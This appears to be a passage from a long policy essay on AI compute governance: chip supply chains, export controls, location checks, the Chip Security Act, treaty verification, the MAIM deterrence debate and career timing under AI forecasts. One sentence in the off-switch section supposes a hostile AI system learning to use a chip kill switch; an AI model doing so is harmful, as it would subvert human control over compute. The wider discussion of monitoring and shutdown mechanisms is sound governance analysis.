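Chips are also easy to withhold. A chip's holder can disconnect it, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it. Once an algorithm is published, any number of people can use it at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

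Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas a research team's talent has no comparable unit. Finally, a handful of companies supply the chips, so a government needs to regulate or persuade only those few.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that inspectors can track. The comparison is imperfect because enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable AI model has many. Controls on compute are therefore more likely than controls on uranium to hinder harmless work.

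### The supply chain, from design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that AI developers use, but pays other companies to manufacture them. These manufacturers use light to print the chips' circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it.

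Each machine is as big as a living room and costs about $150 million. It releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, turning the tin into a plasma that emits the light. Extremely smooth mirrors then focus the light onto the wafer. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival can't copy it quickly.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. After testing, the chips go into servers in data centres. Some AI developers own their data centres, but renting chips from a cloud company is more common.

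| Stage | Leading companies | Position, on figures from 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker of EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips |
| Data centres | Large cloud companies | A few firms dominate the rental market |

This concentration gives the US government less power than it might seem to, because two of the three key companies are foreign. American law applies to some foreign-made chips because manufacturers use American technology to make them, but tighter controls need the cooperation of allies. People with hardware expertise can help decide what to ask of those allies. Restrictions on a part will achieve little if ten companies make it, but may hold up a whole industry if it has no substitute.

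### How many chips a large training run needs

In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number is still a useful benchmark. The size of the cluster follows from a simple formula:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of training)

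An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. It spends some of its time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes it achieves 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10^14. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to do 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 29,000 chips, which would draw about 37 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Sastry and colleagues write that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but their own assumptions of $5.60 per chip-hour and 30% of top speed put the cost above $500 million. The lower figure would pay for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. Either sum is far more than a university laboratory could afford, so a rule with this threshold would not affect academic research.

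The same order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data, because these might help someone design a weapon.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| General reporting threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 5,800 |
| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 29 |

Compute governance suits large general-purpose models but can do very little about small specialised ones, including some of the most worrying for biosecurity. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, needed fewer than 10^23 operations. Twenty-nine chips fit into four servers, which are too small for satellites to find.

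### What hardware specialists do

Some specialists forecast AI progress. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, but the amount of compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more. A forecaster therefore has to judge how long spending can keep growing and whether factories and power stations can keep up.

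Others advise on export controls, where the flaws in a limit may not be obvious. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be legal but were still very useful for training AI. The government closed this gap a year later. An engineer who had designed such chips could probably have predicted the problem.

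A third group plans how to monitor large training runs. For instance, cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents thousands of chips, or governments could keep an international register of chip owners. Technical work on the chips includes developing features that report a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had at most about 30 full-time workers focused on existential risk. Most of the jobs were in research, and employers included Washington think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND. The charity wasn't sure that the US government would want to hire hardware experts directly. It also guessed that the field would eventually need fewer new ideas and more people who could work out the details of particular policies. Events in 2026 suggest that this shift has started.

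### Export controls since 2022

Export controls are by far the most important use of compute governance to date. Their main purpose has been to keep China from getting the compute it needs for leading AI models, and AI safety in general has been a secondary aim at best.

| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making tools for China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
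| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence |
| November 2026 | Restrictions on remote access to chips; formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, with interruptions. Those interruptions matter to specialists working on the details. Anyone who spent 2024 helping to prepare the AI Diffusion Rule saw the government abandon it four months after publication.

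The looser export policy of January 2026 came with many conditions. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to get their chips independently tested in the United States and prove that American customers had enough chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the total performance of the exported chips could not exceed half that of the chips American customers received. Writing conditions like these takes people who know how to measure and test chips.

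There was also some confusion after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may then have bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, said in its May 2026 guidance that such sales had needed a licence all along (BIS, 2026).

### Location checks, from think tank to draft law

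After a chip leaves the factory, an exporter can only rely on what the buyer says about where it ends up. Checking the chip's location could solve this problem, and the idea has progressed further than most other ideas in compute governance.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, the reply could arrive in 3 milliseconds. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so making a distant chip look close would require extracting its key or finding another flaw in its security. Real networks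 add delays, which make the result less precise but can't make a chip look closer than it is.

Think tanks promoted the idea first. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report on 80,000 Hours' reading list, describes how chip features could be used to manage national security risks, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued for location checks. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported AI chips.

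The bill's sponsors said the technology to track chips already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's own representatives telling him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster is a physicist who designed chips before he entered Congress, so he was unusually well placed to question the industry's objection.

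The bill has become weaker. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including periodic inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal background. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

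On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its tracking software. Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) noted that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

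Specialists can take only some of the credit. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) links the growing support in Congress to a scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to keep a similar export measure out of the defence bill. The researchers couldn't have planned the scandal, but Congress had a fairly detailed proposal ready when it came. Much policy work depends on such events to have any impact, and nobody can predict which proposals will benefit.

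### Renting chips instead of importing them

Location checks don't detect remote use, so a chip in Malaysia passes every check even if a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. The House voted 369 to 22 for a bill on this problem, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and the government then issued its own rule in November 2026.

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

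"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. With that many chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

A Chinese company could try to get round the limit by renting 700 chips in each of 40 places. To prevent this, the rule counts chips together if their data centres are linked to work as one. But a company that only wants to run a finished model doesn't need linked sites, so it might still be able to rent a great deal of compute in small portions. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of counting chips key issues for public comments, which the government will accept until 19 January 2027. Hardware specialists could contribute to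 these comments right away.

It is less clear where they should work. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so BIS would have been the wrong agency for someone who wanted to draft it.

### Will AI need fewer chips?

Better algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with fewer operations each year. If the number halved annually, to use a hypothetical rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, or 900 H100s running for 100 days. If the cost of using chips also fell by three quarters, training the model would cost about $4 million instead of over $500 million. A rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover it.

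Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading companies benefit from the same improvements and use them to build even better models. As long as extra compute keeps helping, new abilities should appear first at the few companies with the most chips, where a regulator can anticipate them. Society can then build defences before everyone else catches up.

Using compute governance to gain time makes sense if the delay is long enough. For an ability that helps people make biological weapons, the important date is when the hundredth group gets it, and compute governance can only delay that. The delay may be short. Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best downloadable model is only three months behind the best closed ones. Unless the rules also cover developers who publish their weights, watching the leading companies gives the public very little extra time.

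Developers could also spread training across several sites. 80,000 Hours thought compute governable partly because the chips for a leading model had to be in the same place to exchange data quickly. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw progress towards splitting a run between data centres, though they considered training on huge numbers of scattered gaming chips infeasible. If a developer divided the 29,000 chips between ten sites, each site would draw less than 4 megawatts and be much harder to notice from above. But someone would still have to buy all 29,000 chips, so sales records and location checks would work almost as well.

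### Smuggling and Chinese-made chips

Buyers do evade the controls. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In March the US Justice Department had charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology there. That figure is a prosecutor's allegation, taken from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If it is right, this one case roughly matched Nvidia's $2.4 billion of legal sales to China in its latest quarter. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 60,000 chips, twice as many as the example run needs.

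Supporters of controls can answer that smuggling on this scale shows the need for better tracking. Three companies that make tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act and acknowledged that they would profit from it.

Chips made in China are a more lasting problem. A Chinese manufacturer without EUV machines can use older equipment, but its chips will be less efficient. If they were a third as fast as an H100, the example run would need 87,000 of them and a lot more electricity. That would be expensive, but a determined government could pay for it. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the United States would lose most of its influence over Chinese AI development.

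One response is to restrict chip-making equipment as well. The MATCH Act, another of the bills that Scott approved, would limit sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Beijing has condemned the plans, as the title of Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) indicates.

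Four years of controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind, but the controls have never been tight enough to show what a real shortage would do. For most of that time, Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, and they could buy some legally and smuggle others. The gap between the best models may also be the wrong measure of the controls' effect, because AI companies use most of their compute to run models, not to train them. A country short of chips might match its rival's best model but be able to run far fewer copies of it. The controls have probably made AI more expensive for Chinese companies, but it is hard to say how much they have slowed them down.

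### Privacy and the off switch

Compute governance requires companies to tell regulators things they would rather keep secret. The size of a training run shows competitors how much they would have to spend to catch up, and a cloud company's records may reveal its customers' plans. A government database of such information would also be an attractive target for spies.

The danger to ordinary people is small if the rules stay narrow. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them would not affect anyone's laptop or phone. Regulators may also not need to see much of a company's work, because future chips might make it possible to prove that a training run complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it. This would be especially valuable in an agreement between rival states, but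 researchers still have to show that the technology is secure.

Features that control chips are more worrying than features that report on them. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital licence that a regulator must renew regularly. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. In another proposal, a very large training run could start only after several parties approved it with their own digital keys, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

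Such a switch could stop a dangerous project within minutes. But a hacker or a hostile AI system might also learn to use it, and a government could use it against companies it dislikes. Requiring several keys makes abuse by one party harder, but it also gives each party a veto over useful work. The 19 authors disagree about which of these mechanisms are desirable, and they suggest reserving the most drastic ones for catastrophic risks. The Chip Security Act is much more modest, since it covers where chips are and doesn't require a way to turn them off. Still, an engineer who designs a secure location check is developing some of the technology an off switch would need, and has little say in what a later government does with it.

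### Will hardware experts just make better chips?

People usually learn about AI chips by helping to make them. 80,000 Hours says that the most useful experience probably comes from companies like Nvidia, and that working in the industry normally requires a degree in computer engineering. Someone who follows this advice may spend years making chips faster and cheaper before doing any work on governance.

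Work that makes compute cheaper speeds up AI development and also makes AI harder to govern, because controls on compute work best when compute is expensive and only a few companies can afford enough of it.

One junior engineer, whom Nvidia could easily replace, makes very little difference to either. The more serious risk is that the engineer never leaves for a lower-paid job in policy. Some jobs in the industry reduce both problems. Hardware security, for example, is directly useful for location checks and does much less to make chips faster.

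80,000 Hours is most enthusiastic about people who already know the field, since they can avoid the problem by moving into policy now. It says it is unclear whether people with no hardware background should choose this path, unless they are especially excited about the subject or likely to be very good at it.

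## Whether the three strategies support or undermine each other

Each of the three careers can serve either denial or coordination. Denial means keeping powerful AI away from rivals and reckless groups, and coordination means getting rivals to accept limits that apply to all of them. For example, a hardware expert who moves into policy might help keep chips out of China (denial) or help China and the United States agree on how to use them (coordination).

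| Path | Work that serves denial | Work that serves coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Stopping the theft of model weights | Letting a country prove what it is doing without exposing its secrets |
| AI hardware | Designing export controls and tracing smuggled chips | Counting chips and checking what they are used for |
| China expertise | Judging which Chinese buyers and projects to restrict | Finding terms that both governments could accept |

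Both columns list much of the same technology, which is a good reason to recommend the three careers together. But one specialist's success at denial can make another's work on coordination harder.

### What an agreement would need

80,000 Hours argues in its security review that a treaty or a negotiated pause in AI development is very difficult to establish unless outsiders can check the computers involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what such checks might look like. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, which leaves out universities and home computers.

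Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every new leading model for its ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back any model that failed. Each country would declare its large data centres and the work it had done there. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared work.
- The models pass the agreed tests.
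- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Neither country has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating parts of a training run on a small cluster of chips that both countries trust, and seeing whether they get the same result. Power meters would help show whether any work had been left out of the declaration. If the declared work accounts for 20 megawatts of a data centre's consumption but the meters show 30, a third of the power went to something else. Hardware specialists would have to work out how much power the declared work should have used, which depends on how efficiently the chips ran.

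Security specialists would try to fool the meters and break into the sealed equipment before a government did. They would also have to protect the secrets of the country under inspection, since neither side will let its rival copy its model weights. One proposal is a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it confidentially against the declaration. China and the United States may each distrust a check built into the other's chips, but both could examine the design of this device. Some versions would fit existing chips.

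The rest of the evidence would come from people. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. A whistleblower might need a guarantee of asylum, and interviews would have to be held somewhere neutral. China specialists could judge whether an engineer in Shenzhen would believe such a guarantee, and notice when a translated answer avoided the question.

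A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check in a scheme like this, so the scheme is only as reliable as that check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% in hidden ones, the government will build a hidden one and escape detection 60% of the time. Better power meters wouldn't change that, but better intelligence about where the chips went might. This is the best argument that the three careers support each other, since a shortage of one kind of specialist can waste the work of the other two.

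Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested. The researchers expect a determined state could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

Others doubt that governments would ever accept the checks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead form a kind of cartel and enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Devices that check a declaration without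 revealing the underlying data would reduce the need for such intrusive inspections, which is another reason for security specialists to work on coordination.

Stricter agreements involve more intrusive checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. If these couldn't rule out forbidden work, the chips' owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

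### Do export controls harm cooperation?

Export controls produce some of the information that an agreement would need. Treaty inspectors would miss the same smuggled chips that American officials can't find, so one tracking system could help enforce the controls and verify an agreement. But controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which don't appear in American sales records, so denial can remove information that coordination depends on.

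People who worry about AI catastrophes disagree about how broad the controls should be. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney support limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and keeping the United States competitive. They say their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shares both aims. They also leave open the possibility of a treaty with China backed by better verification. On this view, a government can restrict its rival and negotiate with it at the same time.

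Baker and colleagues are more critical of broad restrictions. They say policies are blunt partly because verification is lacking, and point out that American chip controls affect harmless uses in over a dozen countries as well as the military uses they are meant to stop. If the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, its companies might sell more of them without giving up the security aims behind the bans. 80,000 Hours warns in its hardware review that restricting access to compute could increase geopolitical tensions or concentrate power, but it doesn't estimate how likely either is.

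The record since 2022 shows that talks are possible while controls are in force, contrary to the simplest version of the objection. Official talks took place in 2024 and 2026, and the new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But nobody can say whether the talks would have achieved more without the controls.

Controls could also give China a reason to accept inspection, if the United States offered chips in return. This would work only if the United States were willing to relax the controls, because China gains nothing by letting inspectors in if it expects the controls to stay regardless. A specialist who makes controls more precise, so that officials can lift them for a particular data centre, helps coordination more than one who only makes them tighter.

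### The deterrence argument

Better security could also affect relations between rivals by changing what each fears from the other. The best-known argument about this comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur). The paper is about superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

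The paper argues that a country on the verge of superintelligence threatens its rivals because it might dominate them if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by destroying data centres. If every government expects this, none will race to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

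MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise against protecting AI development from sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. That conflicts with the advice to train people who can defend AI companies against the most capable states. Defences meant to keep out criminals (SL3) would fit the theory well enough, but defences meant to keep out those states (SL5) might not.

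Protection against theft could make a strike more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if it were dominated and 30 if it launched a strike, which is certain to work. While the rival can steal the leader's models, it puts its chance of being dominated at 20%. Its expected loss from waiting is 20, so it waits. If better security ends the theft and raises that chance to 40%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 40, and striking becomes the better option.

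Protection against sabotage has the opposite effect. If stronger defences make the strike work only half the time, the rival loses 30 by striking and still faces half of the expected loss of 40. The total is 50, so it goes back to waiting. Security specialists may do both kinds of work in the same job, so the job's effect on the risk of war can be hard to predict.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only remaining threat, a dangerously unstable situation. So strong defences might make attacks rarer but much worse.

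### Why critics doubt it

Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and perhaps no single step will seem worth a war. A rival may also miss the progress or misjudge how dangerous it is. And a threat of sabotage is hard to believe if carrying it out could start a nuclear war. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

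In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives a country absolute power. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's projects instead of threatening them, to stay well informed and to make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

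Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of attack comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would make it more orderly. Governments could agree on a series of escalating responses and on what would trigger them. The main trigger Hendrycks and Khoja propose is AI systems carrying out AI research without people. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave a rival time to act. They also argue that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, and that governments will accept inspections only if refusing them has consequences.

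The reply is reasonable about attribution but less convincing about the trigger. If AI takes over research one task at a time, even people inside the company may find it hard to identify the last human contribution, and a foreign intelligence service would have to recognise it from outside. The critics' argument also has a weakness, because a government may strike on a mistaken belief. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a nuclear rival's weapons in one reliable first strike, but Karl Mueller points out that leaders could still act because they feared that it would.

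Mazarr's remedy also makes coordination harder. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in one attack, but treaty inspectors would need to rule out hidden data centres. Strengthening the defences of known sites avoids this conflict, since a government can let inspectors count the chips in a building without giving them access to the weights.

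### Who ends up with the power

Successful denial leaves powerful AI in fewer hands. Wildeford and Delaney question whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, partly because models are easy to steal and China could use theft to stay competitive. In a reply to their article, a defender of the MAIM paper described stealing weights as arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Security specialists who stop such theft would remove a check on the leading country, and perhaps on a single company within it.

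Coordination can concentrate power too. The draft treaty mentioned above would allow mechanisms for an executive council to disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. These safeguards are sensible, but a country that gains its lead through secrecy and export controls has no equivalent, because no other party has to approve what it does. Coordination therefore has the advantage here, if the agreement includes the safeguards from the start.

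### Choosing without a ranking

None of 80,000 Hours' three current career reviews says whether denial or coordination should come first. The China review favours coordination, while the security and hardware reviews recommend work that serves each aim. Readers could therefore end up working against each other. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that jobs at Chinese semiconductor or cloud companies could be worth exploring, though it hasn't investigated them in detail. A reader who took one could be helping a company that another reader, at a Washington think tank, was trying to cut off from advanced chips.

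The lack of a ranking is understandable, since the right balance depends on how close dangerous AI is and how far the two governments can trust each other, but it leaves individuals to decide. Someone who mainly fears that a reckless group will get hold of a dangerous model has good reason to work on protecting its weights. Those who think the race itself is the greater danger should prefer verification or dialogue, and should be wary of an employer whose main goal is to stay ahead.

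Security and hardware specialists can put off choosing between the two aims, because tamper-resistant equipment and reliable ways to count chips are useful for both. Chaver also thinks the main problems in AI security overlap so much that people can move between them fairly easily. China specialists have to choose much earlier in their careers, because years of close contact with Chinese colleagues may keep them from holding a security clearance, and they may lose those colleagues' trust if they spend years working for an American security agency.

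## Long training when AI advances quickly

Specialists who choose a direction early have to guess which skills people will need when their training ends. The case for training beginners therefore also assumes that it makes sense to start now for jobs that will matter in several years. 80,000 Hours accepted this for hardware in 2023, when it was "pretty comfortable" recommending that people start building skills for later use. The researchers it spoke to saw a strong need for hardware experts at the time, but it was less clear that the need would last another five years.

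### How long it takes to become useful

80,000 Hours says the most useful kind of hardware expertise takes "some years" of study or work. A school-leaver who does the usual computer engineering degree, and perhaps a master's, could easily need five years or more.

Conversational Chinese takes 6 to 18 months to learn, and the formal written language takes several years. Specialists also have to learn about the country itself. 80,000 Hours counts people as having good knowledge of China's role in global problems only after at least three years of studying the subject or living there. Todd says he learned the language two or three times faster than usual by living in China, spending as much time as possible in one-to-one conversation and memorising common words with an app.

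80,000 Hours doesn't say how long it takes to train for security work. It thinks professional experience is extremely helpful for anyone entering AI security, and it tells people who already have that experience to start applying for jobs right away.

### The chance of arriving in time

Suppose there is a decisive period in which people can still change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. It might end in a disaster, or because governments and companies have already made the important choices, or because AI does the specialists' work better than they can. If the chance that it ends is the same every year, then:

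chance of arriving in time = (1 − annual chance that the period ends)^(years of preparation)

Two invented rates, 10% and 30% a year, give these results:

| Preparation | Example | At 10% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | A security engineer who learns about AI | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 18 months | Conversational Chinese, for a slower learner | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Three years | Good knowledge of China | 0.73 | 0.34 |
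| Five years | A hardware degree and some work experience | 0.59 | 0.17 |

If there is a 10% chance each year that it becomes too late to contribute, a beginner who needs five years of training has a better than even chance of finishing in time. If the chance is 30% a year, about five in six such beginners would finish too late, while most people who need only six months would finish in time.

At the lower rate, people who finish training in time have on average another 9.5 years to work, compared with 2.8 years at the higher rate. Allowing for the risk of finishing too late, someone who trains for five years can expect 5.6 useful years at the lower rate but less than six months at the higher one. The engineer who needs six months can expect 9 years at the lower rate and 2.3 years at the higher one.

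A beginner can often choose a quicker way to help, such as running the office of an AI safety organisation. If that job takes six months to get, a specialist post that takes five years would have to do 1.6 times as much good per year to be the better choice at 10%, and five times as much at 30%. A rare hardware expert advising a government might do five times as much good, but one of many security engineers at a large company probably wouldn't. A good fallback career limits the loss to someone who finishes training too late, but the work they trained for still doesn't get done.

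The same arithmetic gives experienced people a reason to hurry. At 30% a year, a security engineer who waits two years before moving into AI roughly halves their chance of arriving in time.

### What current forecasts imply

The invented rates are close to what some informed people believe. At 10% a year, the period has an even chance of ending by mid-2033, and at 30%, within two years.

In an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, slower growth in computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, possibly for several decades. Todd also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had put the chance of automating AI research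 by the end of 2028 at 60%. If the decisive period ended when AI research was automated, Clark's estimate would imply about a 29% chance each year of the period ending.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update was written in November 2026, so this implies a chance of roughly 31–60% a year. At 60%, the five-year trainee has a 1% chance of arriving in time, compared with 63% for the six-month entrant.

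Their main new evidence was an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in the project's most aggressive model. But outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

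METR's public tests also show rapid progress. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original results showed it doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold, for example from one day of work to about three months, in the first two years of an undergraduate hardware degree started today.

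Ordinary work is messier than these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months if task lengths in real work also doubled every four months, but Naam found that the gap was growing, so the delay could be much longer.

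Forecasters have also revised their predictions a lot, this year mostly towards faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. In January, Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

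A single forecast that could shift by a year before next summer is a poor basis for a five-year plan. Uncertainty also slightly strengthens the case for long training. Someone who thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely should give the five-year trainee a 38% chance of arriving in time, which is low but more than twice the chance if 30% is correct.

### Planning for more than one timeline

Some people argue that everyone should act as if the shortest timeline were true. If AI arrives soon, the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the problem, so each of them will matter more. If it arrives later, people can usually still change their plans.

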